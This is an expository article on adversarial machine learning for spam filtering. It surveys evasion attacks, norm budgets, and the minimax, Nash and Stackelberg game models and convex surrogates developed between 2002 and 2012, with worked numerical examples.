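# Attacker-defender games in secure learning and the regularised surrogates that replaced them

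## The problem: a classifier whose inputs are edited by an attacker

Secure learning, which most researchers call adversarial machine learning, is the study of machine learning models whose inputs an opponent can alter. Its oldest cases come from computer security, where models filter spam, detect malware, and flag intrusions or fraudulent card payments. Someone trains a classifier (a rule that sorts inputs into classes) on past examples, and the people it should catch then change what they send. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, traces its first work to 2004, when researchers showed that a few careful edits could get a spam message past a filter while keeping the message readable. Much of the work since then describes a game between a learner, who chooses the classifier, and an attacker, who changes the inputs. Many of these games proved slow or practically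 impossible to solve exactly, so a second line of work replaces them with something close to ordinary training.

### Training a linear classifier

A spam filter first turns each message into a list of numbers, its features. Suppose there are only two: how often the words "free" and "winner" occur per hundred words. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and then adds a constant b, which gives the score

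w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b.

A positive score means spam and a negative one means legitimate mail. With weights w = (3, 4) and bias b = −5, a message with features x = (1, 1) scores 3 + 4 − 5 = 2, so the filter blocks it. Messages that score 0 lie on the decision boundary, which is a straight line when there are two features.

Real filters of this type differ mainly in size. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) trained two filters with just under 290,000 features on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both filters consisted of a set of weights and a threshold.

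Training means choosing w and b from examples with known labels, y = +1 for spam and y = −1 for legitimate mail. The obvious yardstick is the number of mistakes, but that number jumps at the boundary and is flat everywhere else, so an optimisation program has no slope to follow. The support vector machine, a standard method for training linear classifiers, uses the hinge loss instead:

max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)).

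The loss is zero when a message is on the correct side and its score has an absolute value of at least 1. Otherwise, the loss increases linearly as the score moves toward the wrong side. The example message has label +1 and score 2, so its loss is max(0, 1 − 2) = 0. A spam message with a score of 0.4 would have a loss of 0.6, even though the filter would still block it.

To the summed losses the learner adds a regulariser, or penalty: a term that grows with the size of the weights. A common choice is half the squared length of w, which is 12.5 for w = (3, 4). If the learner halves everything, to w = (1.5, 2) and b = −2.5, every verdict stays the same and the example message still has a loss of 0, but the penalty falls to 3.125. The whole training problem is then to minimise, over w and b,

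r(w, b) + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)),

where r is the penalty and the sum runs over the training messages. The usual reason for the penalty is statistical. A learner who may pick any weights at all can fit the accidents of one sample of mail, and such a filter does badly on the next sample.

That reasoning assumes that the next sample will resemble the last. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2018), in *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning*, state the standard assumption that training data and future data are drawn independently from the same distribution. Many applications violate it slightly because conditions change over time. Spam is a more awkward case. Brückner (2012), in the doctoral thesis *Prediction Games*, which uses spam filtering as its running example, points out that future messages depend on the filter itself, since spammers write them with the filter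 in mind. Choosing a different filter therefore changes the data it will face.

### Evasion

An evasion attack changes an input at the time of use so that a trained classifier gets it wrong. Spammers have long done this by misspelling "bad" words, which are typical of spam, and by adding "good" words, which are typical of legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek measured how many good words it takes to get half of the blocked spam past each of two filters. They rescaled each filter's weights so that the median blocked message scored exactly 1 above the threshold, so adding any set of words with weights summing to −1 would be enough. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam. Words that are frequent in news or online discussion but rare in spam worked far better. With the best source of text for each filter, 112 words were enough against one and 149 against the other. An attacker who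 could send test messages and see the verdicts needed only 30.

Those filters are two decades old, but attackers still use the tactic. *Too salty to handle*, a report by the security research team Cisco Talos, describes widespread "hidden text salting" in email monitored from March 2024 to July 2025. Senders add irrelevant text that the recipient cannot see. One scam that imitated PayPal included a cheerful sentence about an order, set in type one pixel high. Attackers can also calculate the most damaging change to the numerical features and translate it back into words. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) cites an attack of this kind that got more than 90 percent of the altered spam past the classifiers tested.

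Evasion is one of several kinds of attack on learning systems. According to the OECD's summary, the taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (2025) also covers privacy attacks and data poisoning. Poisoning is a different problem from evasion because the attacker corrupts the examples that the learner trains on.

### What a given budget buys: norms and dual norms

A spammer can edit a message only so much, because it still has to sell something. The usual model limits the size of the attacker's change δ to a budget ε. A norm measures the size of a list of numbers such as δ. Three norms are common: the Euclidean norm, or ordinary length (ℓ2); the largest absolute change to any single feature (ℓ∞); and the sum of the absolute changes to all features (ℓ1).

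With a linear classifier, a change δ moves the score by exactly w·δ, whatever the message was to begin with. The attacker therefore needs to know only how far w·δ can go within the budget. The dual norm of w answers this. It is the largest value of w·δ over all changes δ of size at most 1, and a budget of ε lowers the score of a spam message by at most ε times the dual norm. Each way of measuring the change has its own dual norm. For the example message, with its score of 2 and a budget of 0.5, the results are:

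| What the budget of 0.5 limits | Dual norm of w = (3, 4) | Best change | Drop in score | New score | New hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length of the change | √(3² + 4²) = 5 | (−0.3, −0.4) | 2.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Change to each feature | 3 + 4 = 7 | (−0.5, −0.5) | 3.5 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| Total change over all features | max(3, 4) = 4 | (0, −0.5) | 2 | 0 | 1 |

With a Euclidean budget, the attacker does best to cut both words in proportion to their weights. If each feature may move by up to 0.5 independently, the attacker should cut both words by 0.5. If the total change may not exceed 0.5, the attacker should cut only "winner", which has the larger weight, by the full 0.5. The message then lands exactly on the boundary, which Brückner counts as an error.

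Which filters look fragile depends on the norm. A spammer who can alter only one feature benefits most from the one with the largest weight, and by that measure the more accurate of Lowd and Meek's two filters was more vulnerable. Its strongest sign of legitimate mail provided 63 percent of what the median blocked message needed to get through, compared with 13 percent for the other filter. Vorobeychik (2023), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, observes that security researchers have tended to use ℓ1 or ℓ2 and computer vision researchers ℓ2 or ℓ∞, more from convention than from any analysis of real threats. No norm measures whether an edited piece of malware still runs. How useful a guarantee against changes of Euclidean length 0.5 is therefore depends on how well that norm models the real attacker.

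### Who moves first, and what each player wants

A learner who expects evasion can try to allow for it in advance. To set this up as a game, let w be the learner's parameters (including b), and let D′ be the training data D after the attacker has altered it. The learner wants to minimise an objective L(w, D′), and the attacker wants to minimise another, A(w, D′). In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012), L combines a penalty for classification errors with a penalty on w, while A combines a penalty for classifications the attacker doesn't want with a penalty for altering the data. The edited training messages stand in for future mail, which neither player has yet.

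This picture simplifies a good deal by merging all senders, honest and dishonest, into one player and treating each round as a separate game. Brückner defends the second simplification by arguing that spammers rent networks of hijacked computers for each campaign and want every campaign to make a profit, so they have little reason to lose one round to gain in a later one.

In a zero-sum game the attacker's gain is exactly the learner's loss. A learner who expects the worst then solves the minimax problem

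min over w of max over D′ of L(w, D′).

The zero-sum model is the simplest, but it is often too pessimistic. The example message is 2/5 = 0.4 from the boundary, so a spammer who only wants it delivered can stop at a Euclidean change just over 0.4. The zero-sum attacker makes the full change of 0.5, because the hinge loss keeps rising after the message passes the filter. Brückner and colleagues make the same criticism using fraud, where a criminal's wish for profit conflicts with an email provider's wish for accurate filtering but is not its exact opposite.

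Suppose instead that each player has its own aim and that both move at once, neither seeing the other's choice. The natural solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair (w\*, D\*) from which neither player gains by changing alone:

L(w\*, D\*) = min over w of L(w, D\*), and A(w\*, D\*) = min over D′ of A(w\*, D′).

Such a pair may not exist. *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (2022) notes that simultaneous games of this kind can lack an equilibrium unless the players randomise, as people do in rock-paper-scissors. Having several equilibria is also a problem, because if the learner plays its part of one and the attacker its part of another, both can do arbitrarily badly. Brückner and colleagues therefore regard the equilibrium as a sensible plan only when there is exactly one.

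In a Stackelberg game one player commits first and the other responds after seeing the choice. With the learner in front, the attacker picks a best response, that is, some D′ that minimises A(w, D′). Write R(w) for the set of best responses to w. The learner solves

min over w of max over D′ in R(w) of L(w, D′),

where the inner maximum covers the case in which several responses suit the attacker equally well. The formula looks like minimax, but the attacker now does only what serves the attacker. The order can also be reversed. If the learner sees the new, unlabelled mail before training, Brückner treats the task as one of learning from data whose distribution has shifted.

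For a filter that anyone can test, the Stackelberg assumption is probably closer to the truth than simultaneous play. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016) argues that even the Stackelberg model is too pessimistic, because it gives the attacker full knowledge of the classifier, and Brückner and colleagues add that email providers do not publish their defences. But spammers can study a filter by sending it messages, as Zhou and colleagues point out. In Lowd and Meek's results, such probing cut the number of words needed from over a hundred to 30, which suggests that it recovers much of what secrecy protects.

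### Robust optimisation and the cost of the game

Robust optimisation leaves out the attacker's motives altogether. The learner fixes a set of allowed changes and picks the parameters with the smallest worst-case loss:

min over w, b of { r(w, b) + Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·(xᵢ + δᵢ) + b)) }.

This amounts to a zero-sum game in which the learner moves first and the attacker has a fixed budget. The learner chooses w and b in the outer problem, and the attacker maximises over δᵢ in the inner one. In this version each message has its own budget, so the attacker can change every message by the full amount at once. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, consider this overly conservative and study a shared budget, which limits the total change summed over all training messages. With a thousand messages and a budget of 0.5, the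 attacker's changes can total 500 if the budget applies per message, but only 0.5 if it is shared.

Nested problems like these can take too much computing time at the sizes people need. The learner improves w in many small steps, and each step requires the attacker's answer to the current w for every message. With 500,000 messages and 1,000 steps, that is 500 million inner problems. This is manageable if each has a ready formula, as in the table above, but may not be if each needs its own search.

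Some of the games belong to a class of problems that is NP-hard. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for every case of it would also yield fast methods for a huge family of other problems, including many in scheduling and routing. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The term describes the worst case, so particular instances can still be easy. Brückner's Stackelberg game is a bilevel problem, an optimisation with the constraint that another optimisation has been solved. Bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, even when every formula in them is linear. Minimising the number of training errors is also NP-hard, so the hinge loss is already an easier substitute for the learner's real objective.

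A surrogate for the game is an easier problem that the learner solves in its place. (Biggio and Roli use the word differently, for the copy of a filter that an attacker trains to practise on.) Some surrogates have exactly the same solution as the original problem under certain conditions. For example, Xu and colleagues proved that, under a shared budget, robust training of a support vector machine can be equivalent to training with a penalty. Other surrogates only approximate the original solution, and a learner who relies on one needs to know how close the approximation is.

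## The first attacker-aware classifiers, 2002–2008

The earliest minimax classifiers came from outside security research and addressed the problem that a learner has only a sample of the data and must guess at the rest. In *Minimax Probability Machine*, Lanckriet, Bhattacharyya and colleagues assumed that the learner knows only the mean and covariance matrix of each class. The covariance matrix records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The learner picks the linear boundary with the lowest worst-case error rate across all distributions that have those means and covariances.

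There are infinitely many distributions to consider, but an older theorem gives the worst one's error rate directly. If a class has mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, its scores have mean w·μ + b and standard deviation √(wᵀΣw). Suppose the mean score lies κ standard deviations inside the correct side of the boundary. Then at most 1/(1 + κ²) of the class can fall on the wrong side. The learner therefore wants the largest κ that holds for both classes at once, and finds it by solving

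min over w of √(wᵀΣ₊w) + √(wᵀΣ₋w), subject to w·(μ₊ − μ₋) = 1,

where + and − mark the two classes. This is a convex problem, meaning that any local minimum is also the global one, so a standard solver can find the answer reliably. The work grows with the cube of the number of features, and the journal version, Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues (2002), in *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification*, puts the complexity close to that of a support vector machine.

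The guarantee is loose. With κ = 2, the error rate cannot exceed 20 percent, whereas for a normal distribution it would be 2.3 percent. On a diabetes data set, Lanckriet and colleagues could guarantee an accuracy of only 31.2 percent for a linear boundary that scored 73.8 percent in tests. The guarantee also fails if the means move, as they do when spammers start padding their messages with good words.

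In *Robust Classification with Interval Data*, El Ghaoui, Lanckriet and Natsoulis (2003) treated each individual input as uncertain, known to the learner only within certain limits. This resembles the budget that limits the change to each feature, except that every feature has its own limit. If feature j can be off by ρⱼ in either direction, the score falls by at most Σⱼ ρⱼ|wⱼ|. For the two-word filter with w = (3, 4), limits of 0.5 and 0.1 give a maximum drop of 1.5 + 0.4 = 1.9. Part of the mathematics of evasion therefore existed before anyone applied it to an opponent. El Ghaoui had already linked support vector machines to robust linear programming in a 2002 workshop talk, *Robust Convex Optimization in Classification Problems*.

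### A spammer with a price list

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) introduced an attacker with its own payoffs. The learner gains utility for each correct classification, loses it for each error, and may also lose it for measuring a feature. The attacker gains utility for each spam message that gets through and loses it for each feature changed. In the experiments, the attacker gained 20 for a delivered spam message and lost 1 for each word added. The learner gained 1 for a correct classification, lost 1 for a missed spam message, and lost 10, 100 or 1,000 for blocking a legitimate one. The game is not zero-sum, because the attacker gains nothing when the filter blocks legitimate mail, and the learner gains nothing from the utility the attacker loses by changing features.

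The filter is naive Bayes, the usual spam classifier of the time. It treats the features as independent within each class, so every feature contributes its own log-odds, the logarithm of how much likelier its value is in spam than in legitimate mail. The filter adds these up and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Call the excess the gap. The attacker's problem is to find the cheapest set of changes that lowers the log-odds by at least the gap:

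min Σ (cost of each change made), subject to Σ (fall in log-odds from each change) ≥ gap,

with at most one new value per feature. If the cheapest set costs less than a delivered message is worth, the attacker makes the changes. Otherwise the message goes out as it was.

Starting with the change that lowers the log-odds most per unit of cost does not always minimise the total cost. Suppose the gap is 6 and three changes are available: one lowers the log-odds by 5 at a cost of 3, and two others lower it by 3 each at a cost of 2 each. The first change lowers the log-odds most per unit of cost, but it leaves a gap of 1, and closing that gap raises the total cost to 5. The other two changes together close the whole gap at a cost of 4. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. Dalvi and colleagues avoid the difficulty by rounding log-odds to whole steps. A program then tabulates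 the lowest-cost way to cover w steps using only the first i features. To fill in an entry, it tries each possible change to feature i and adds its cost to the lowest cost of covering the remaining steps with the first i − 1 features. If the gap is W steps, the running time is at most proportional to W times the total number of values that the features can take. Finer steps bring the answer as close to exact as the attacker likes, but they increase W.

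The learner now replies to this attacker. A message x′ in the inbox may be what the spammer originally wrote, or it may be a disguise for something else. The learner therefore replaces the probability of seeing x′ as spam with

P′(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every original x that the attacker would turn into x′,

and leaves the probabilities for legitimate mail alone. The sum includes x′ itself only if the attacker would have sent it unaltered. Adding up all the possible originals could take exponential time, but those that differ from x′ in a single feature give a lower bound, which worked well in the experiments.

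The learner now treats a message as suspect if it sits just under the old threshold and looks like the easiest disguise for many likely spam messages. Conversely, if the old filter would have blocked x′ and an easy disguise existed, the learner classifies x′ as legitimate, because a calculating spammer would have used the disguise. This rescues some legitimate mail, but a careless spammer who sent x′ undisguised would also get it delivered.

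### Why Dalvi and colleagues stopped after one round

The attacker in this model believes the filter is ordinary naive Bayes, and the learner knows that the attacker believes this. A Nash equilibrium would remove this asymmetry. Dalvi and colleagues state that one always exists in a special case, where each change either carries a penalty of one unit or is impossible, and that a program can find it in time polynomial in the number of possible messages. But nobody knows the exact probability of every possible message, which the program needs.

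The number of strategies generally makes finding an equilibrium impractical. With d yes-or-no features there are 2ᵈ possible messages, and a classifier may assign either label to each, so there are 2 to the power 2ᵈ classifiers. Five features already give over four billion. The best general methods for finding an equilibrium take time exponential in the number of strategies, which makes them triply exponential in d. Dalvi and colleagues also objected that equilibrium play assumes an opponent who plays optimally. They thought this highly unrealistic for spammers, and little in game theory helps when the assumption fails. They therefore settled for a game in which each player makes one move.

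Their main tests used a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The attacker could add up to 20 words, add up to 200 characters' worth of words, or replace up to 20 words with synonyms from a lexical database. With the penalty for blocking legitimate mail set at 10, the filters missed this many of the 481 spam messages:

| Attack | Ordinary naive Bayes | Attacker-aware filter |
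|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not tested |
| Adding words, at a fixed cost per word | 481 | 93 |
| Adding words, at a cost per character | 477 | 94 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding twenty words to spam messages completely defeated the ordinary filter, but the attacker-aware filter performed as well as if there had been no attack. It blocked no legitimate mail in either of the word-adding tests. Most calculations took under 5 milliseconds per message, but the attacker's took about 500 milliseconds when the penalty for adding a word depended on its length.

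These figures are a best case, because the tests used exactly the attacker that the learner had assumed, including its costs. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek objected that real attackers do not have perfect knowledge of the classifier, and studied how much attackers could learn about it. It seems just as doubtful that a real learner would have perfect knowledge of the attacker.

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for repeated rounds. In each round the attacker fitted a naive Bayes model to the current filter's verdicts and attacked that model. The two sides never settled, and the learner's payoff alternated between two values. This happened because the good words that spammers add become common in spam and stop indicating legitimate mail. The attacker then drops them, they disappear from spam, and after another round they indicate legitimate mail again.

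### Deleting the K most useful features

*Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) dropped the attacker's penalties for altering a message and made the game zero-sum. The attacker can delete up to K features from each message by setting them to zero, and aims only to raise the learner's hinge loss. A deleted feature could be a word that spammers have stopped using or a dead pixel in a camera. The learner minimises the usual regularisation penalty plus the worst-case hinge loss.

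The attacker can find the worst deletion for each message without searching all "d choose K" possibilities, where d is the number of features. Feature j contributes cⱼ = y·wⱼ·xⱼ to the score in favour of the correct label, and deleting it removes that amount regardless of which other features are deleted. The worst deletion therefore removes the K features with the largest contributions. For example, a spam message with contributions 4, 3, 1 and −2 and no constant term has a score of 6 and a hinge loss of 0. With K = 2, the attacker deletes the features contributing 4 and 3, which lowers the score to −1 and raises the loss to 2.

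This solves the attacker's problem for fixed weights, but the learner still faces a minimum over w with a maximum inside it. To merge the two, Globerson and Roweis first write the attacker's haul as

s = max over α of Σⱼ αⱼcⱼ, with 0 ≤ αⱼ ≤ 1 and Σⱼ αⱼ = K,

where αⱼ is the fraction of feature j that the attacker deletes. Allowing fractions changes nothing, because the best choice in a linear problem of this kind lies at a corner of the allowed region, and here every corner consists of zeros and ones. Linear programming duality then replaces the maximum with a minimum of equal value:

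s = min over z and v of Kz + Σⱼ vⱼ, with vⱼ ≥ 0 and z + vⱼ ≥ cⱼ.

One can read z as a fixed amount counted for each of the K deletions, and vⱼ as the amount by which feature j's contribution exceeds z, if it does. In the example, z = 3 and the largest contribution exceeds it by 1, so the total is 2·3 + 1 = 7, which is what the attacker removed. The total is larger if z is too low or too high. For instance, z = 0 and z = 4 both give 8.

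Now everything inside the learner's problem is a minimum, so the learner can choose w, z and v together. With a separate zᵢ and vᵢ for each training message and a variable ξᵢ for its loss, the game becomes

min ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ, subject to
ξᵢ ≥ 1 − yᵢ w·xᵢ + Kzᵢ + Σⱼ vᵢⱼ, ξᵢ ≥ 0,
zᵢ + vᵢⱼ ≥ yᵢwⱼxᵢⱼ, vᵢⱼ ≥ 0,

where C sets the weight of the losses against the penalty. The awkward products of α and w have gone, and what remains is a convex quadratic program: a quadratic objective with linear constraints. No attacker appears in it, yet its solution is exactly the learner's best strategy in the game.

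This quadratic program has on the order of n times d variables for n messages and d features, whereas an ordinary support vector machine has about n + d. Globerson and Roweis considered it feasible for n and d in the thousands. In a chapter of *Dataset Shift*, the 2008 collection edited by Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, they and two co-authors used 4,000 messages with a vocabulary of 206,908 words, for which the program would need over 800 million variables. They therefore returned to the direct form. The solver finds each message's K largest contributions at the current w, which give the worst-case loss and its slope. Because the loss is convex, the slope defines a plane that never rises above the loss. The solver then minimises the penalty plus the highest of all the planes found so far, and repeats. Each round takes time proportional to nd, and a few hundred rounds were enough.

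The training messages in that experiment came from one inbox and the 7,500 test messages from three others. Accuracy rose from 77.2 percent with a standard support vector machine to 86.6 percent with K = 14, even though the test data had no deletions. That is good evidence that spreading the weight over more words helps when the mail changes, but little evidence that it helps against attackers. The smaller experiments of 2006 did delete features, but at random. On one author's own mail, after training on 50 messages, the robust filter did better with up to 20 deletions. Beyond that, both filters did no better than guessing the more common class.

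An attacker who must delete the same K features from every message seems milder but is harder to handle. The learner's problem is still convex, but the worst deletion can no longer be computed separately for each message, and Globerson and Roweis found no efficient way to compute it. Trying every set of features is impractical at realistic sizes. One of their spam collections has 57 features, so K = 10 would mean about 43 billion sets.

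### Any change with a computable worst case

The cutting-plane method needs only the worst change to each input at the current weights, so it is not limited to deletion. Teo, Globerson and colleagues built a general framework on this observation in *Convex Learning with Invariances*. The attacker in their framework may apply any transformation from a chosen set, such as rotating a handwritten digit slightly or respelling "Viagra" as "V1agra". The set must have limits, since a 6 rotated far enough becomes a 9. For any fixed transformation, the margin violation is linear in the weights, and the maximum of linear functions is convex. The learner's problem is therefore convex however irregular the set of transformations is.

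One of their two solvers starts with an empty list of attacks. It finds the worst transformation of each training input, adds it to the list if it violates the current margin by more than a tolerance ε, and retrains on the listed attacks only. It stops when a full pass adds nothing. The number of steps grows at most with 1/ε², and the list usually stays far shorter than the full set of transformed inputs. In tests on digits with 20 kinds of shift, rotation, scaling and shearing, the classifier depended on about half as many stored examples as one trained on all the transformed copies. The difficult part is now the attacker's search, and the convexity is of little use when no fast routine finds the worst transformation.

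For spam, Teo and colleagues let the attacker multiply up to K word counts by factors between l and u. Deletion is the case l = 0, u = 1. The best attack shrinks words that count towards the correct label and inflates words that count against it, and the attacker can find it by sorting the contributions, in time proportional to d log d. With l = 0.5 and u = 8, the values that did best on a separate tuning set, the strongest single change to the example message above is to multiply its one good word by 8, which moves that word's contribution from −2 to −16. On the same four-inbox data, prepared differently, average accuracy was 74.8 percent for the ordinary hinge loss, 81.7 for deletion and 83.7 for scaling. This attacker cannot add a good word that the message lacked, the main trick in the good-word attacks, because a count of zero stays zero under any factor.

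Dekel and Shamir (2008), in *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, also modelled an attacker who deletes features, but dropped the assumption that all features are equally easy to remove. Each feature j has a value vⱼ, and the attacker may delete any set whose total value is at most N. The required margin grows with the value of the features left intact, and each training message has one constraint for every permitted deletion. With 57 features of value 1 and N = 6, there are more than 36 million constraints per message. Duality again reduces the problem, this time to a linear program in which the numbers of variables and constraints are on the order of the number of training messages times the number of features.

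When every value is 0 or 1 and N is a whole number, the small program has the same solution as the large one. With other values, the small program effectively lets the attacker delete part of a feature, so the learner guards against a slightly stronger attacker than the real one. The small program is an early example of a surrogate with a stated error bound. For inputs of length at most 1, its minimum exceeds the large program's by at most B/γ, where B is the largest allowed weight and γ is the required margin.

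That cap on the largest weight replaces the usual penalty on the squared length of w, which can leave most of the weight on a few features. Dekel and Shamir showed the danger with artificial data that had noisy labels, 20 ordinary features and two more features that copied the label. A support vector machine relied on the copies. With both removed, its error rate was 47.7 percent, compared with 22 percent for the robust classifier. The best possible rate was about 20 percent. The linear program also made clearly fewer errors than Globerson and Roweis's method on their spam and digit tests.

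The same linear program also covers some kinds of feature corruption. If the attacker chooses which features to corrupt but their new values are random with mean zero, the errors tend to cancel, and a margin that grows with the square root of the number of corrupted features is enough. An attacker who also chose the values would be stronger. For large data sets, Dekel and Shamir offered a faster method based on the Perceptron. It takes one message at a time, computes the worst deletion, corrects the weights of the surviving features and clips them to the cap. The final classifier averages the weights from all steps. This method seemed somewhat less accurate than the linear program, though the linear program was so large that they had to train it on pieces of the data and average the results.

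### Convergence and pessimism

By 2008, a learner could either retrain against a spammer with realistic motives or solve exactly for one without them. Both options drew criticism. Biggio and Roli group Dalvi and colleagues' approach with the adversarial training later used for neural networks, as retraining on simulated attacks without formal guarantees of convergence or robustness. This description fits the repeated game better than the single calculated reply, and the alternating payoffs in the repeated game show that the concern was justified. The zero-sum solvers also alternate between attack and defence, but they converge because they keep every earlier plane or attack in the problem and both players compete over a single convex objective.

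The classifier they converge to may be too cautious. The deletion attacker removes the K most incriminating words even if the remaining message could not sell anything, and it edits legitimate training messages as readily as spam, which Dalvi and colleagues' spammer could not do. The chapter in Quiñonero Candela and colleagues concedes that such an attacker "may be too strong" and can make the classifier worse than a plain support vector machine. It proposes choosing K by testing on held-out data, with K = 0 as an option. But held-out data reflect only past changes in the mail, not how a spammer will react to the next filter. Later work on Nash and Stackelberg models again gave the attacker separate costs and, unlike Dalvi and colleagues, sought conditions under which an equilibrium exists and is unique.

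## Nash and Stackelberg models of spam filtering, 2009–2012

Between 2009 and 2012, a group centred on the University of Potsdam built models of spam filtering, which they called prediction games, in which the attacker has its own objective and a computer can still find a solution. *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) analysed a game in which the learner and the attacker move simultaneously. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) let the learner commit first. In 2012, Brückner and colleagues returned to the simultaneous game, partly to repair a proof.

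### Two cost functions that are not opposites

The 2011 and 2012 games share a pair of cost functions. The attacker, who again stands for all senders, replaces each training message xᵢ with an altered version xᵢ′. The simplest version builds on logistic regression, a standard classifier that uses a smooth loss in place of the hinge loss. Leaving out the constant b, the costs are

L(w, D′) = Σᵢ cᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ′)) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

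for the learner and

A(w, D′) = Σᵢ aᵢ log(1 + exp(w·xᵢ′)) + (ρ/2n) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ′ − xᵢ‖²

for the attacker. Here n is the number of training messages. The positive weights cᵢ and aᵢ state how much each player cares about message i, and each set adds up to 1. The learner's cost is that of ordinary logistic regression with a penalty, except that it applies to the altered messages.

The attacker's first term grows with the score, whatever the true label, because an honest sender also loses when the filter blocks a message. The second term penalises editing in proportion to the squared distance between the original and edited feature vectors. If the features merely record which words occur, this squared distance is the number of words added or deleted. The model sets no hard limit on editing, but the attacker stops when further changes would raise the penalty by more than they reduce the first term.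 The parameter ρ therefore controls how much the attacker edits, as the budget ε does in robust optimisation. The model also allows fractions of a word, which no spammer can send. Brückner and colleagues expect this to make the learner more defensive than is ideal, though less so than under a worst-case model.

For legitimate mail the two losses are identical, since both players want a low score. For spam the learner wants a high score and the attacker a low one, but one loss is not the negative of the other. A spam message with a score of 2 gives the learner a loss of 0.13 and the attacker a loss of 2.13. If the attacker brings the score down to −2, the two losses swap. Lowering it further to −4 would raise the learner's loss by another 1.89 but reduce the attacker's by only 0.11, which may not justify the extra editing. A zero-sum attacker would gain the full 1.89 and would have far more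 reason to continue.

This difference shows up in the solutions. On mail from an email service provider, the attacker in the logistic version added 22.5 words to the average spam message and deleted 31.2, but added only 0.7 words to the average legitimate message and deleted 1.0. The attacker was free to alter legitimate mail but had little to gain from doing so.

The separate weights matter when the players value messages differently. Brückner and Scheffer tested such a case in 2009, with a provider that deletes detected spam after a while but must store everything else. The learner weighted each message in proportion to its file size, while the spammer weighted all spam equally and gave legitimate mail no weight. On both of their email collections, the filter from this game gave the best trade-off between storage and delivered legitimate mail at almost every threshold. With equal weights,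 however, a version whose attacker's loss was the exact negative of the learner's did just as well, and slightly better on one collection. In those tests, modelling the attacker's own aims helped only when the two players weighted messages differently.

### When the simultaneous game has exactly one equilibrium

Simultaneous moves suit some filters better than others. Brückner gives the example of a provider that filters outgoing mail. A spammer who ignores the filter soon loses the account and so has little chance to study the filter and react. When a security company releases a filter to customers at intervals, the spammer can react between releases, so the Stackelberg order fits better.

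The simultaneous game has at least one Nash equilibrium under fairly mild conditions. Both losses must be convex and have continuous second derivatives. Both penalties must curve upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, as squared lengths do. The sets of permitted weights and messages must be convex, closed and bounded. Each player then has a single best response to any move of the other, which varies continuously with that move. If each player chose a single number between 0 and 1, the best responses would form two curves in a square, one running from left to right and the other from bottom to top. These curves must cross, and every crossing is an equilibrium.

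The game may have more than one equilibrium. Brückner draws a case with three, one of which is worse for both players than another. In a zero-sum game, the players could safely follow different equilibria, because every pairing of their equilibrium moves gives the same payoffs. In the spam-filtering game, following different equilibria can leave the learner worse off than it would be with the minimax filter. Even with only one equilibrium, the learner has to trust that the attacker knows both cost functions and follows its own interest.

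Brückner and colleagues proved that the equilibrium is unique under three further conditions:

- The two losses have the same curvature at every score.
- The attacker's cost of changing one message does not depend on its changes to the others, unless both players give each message the same weight.
- The product λρ is larger than a bound that depends on the slopes of the losses, the curvature of the penalties and the overlap between the players' weights.

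The logistic losses meet the curvature condition because log(1 + eᶻ) equals z + log(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The two differ by a straight line, which has no curvature. The squared-distance cost treats each message separately, so it meets the condition on the attacker's costs. What remains is

λρ ≥ n Σᵢ cᵢaᵢ.

If every message has weight 1/n for both players, the sum has n terms of 1/n², so the right-hand side is 1 and the condition becomes λ ≥ 1/ρ. With ρ = 8, for example, the learner's parameter λ must be at least 0.125. The bound rises if both players give the most weight to the same messages. If both put half of their total weight on the same 40 of 400 messages, λρ must be at least 2.8.

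Roughly speaking, a small ρ does little to discourage editing, so the attacker reacts strongly to any change in the filter. The learner then needs a stronger penalty on the weights to damp its own reactions, or the response curves may cross more than once. Besides its statistical purpose, the penalty therefore helps to guarantee that the game has a unique equilibrium.

### The flaw in the 2009 proof

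Brückner and Scheffer's 2009 theorem was less restrictive. It required one player's loss to rise with the score and the other's to fall, and both losses to be convex and twice differentiable. The penalties had to be strictly convex but could be of any strength.

Brückner and Scheffer's proof concerned a matrix M that describes how the slope of each player's cost changes when either player moves. The equilibrium is unique if M is positive definite everywhere, meaning that z·Mz is positive for every nonzero vector z. They split M into parts and inferred from the parts' eigenvalues that M was positive definite. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged.) This inference is valid for symmetric matrices, but M is generally not symmetric, because the entries on either side of its diagonal come from different players' costs.

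A matrix whose eigenvalues are all positive need not be positive definite, and the sum of two such matrices can have a negative eigenvalue. For example, the matrix M with rows (1, 4) and (0, 1) has 1 as its only eigenvalue, yet z·Mz = −2 for z = (1, −1). The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (4, 1) also has 1 as its only eigenvalue, but adding it to M gives the matrix with rows (2, 4) and (4, 2), whose eigenvalues are 6 and −2.

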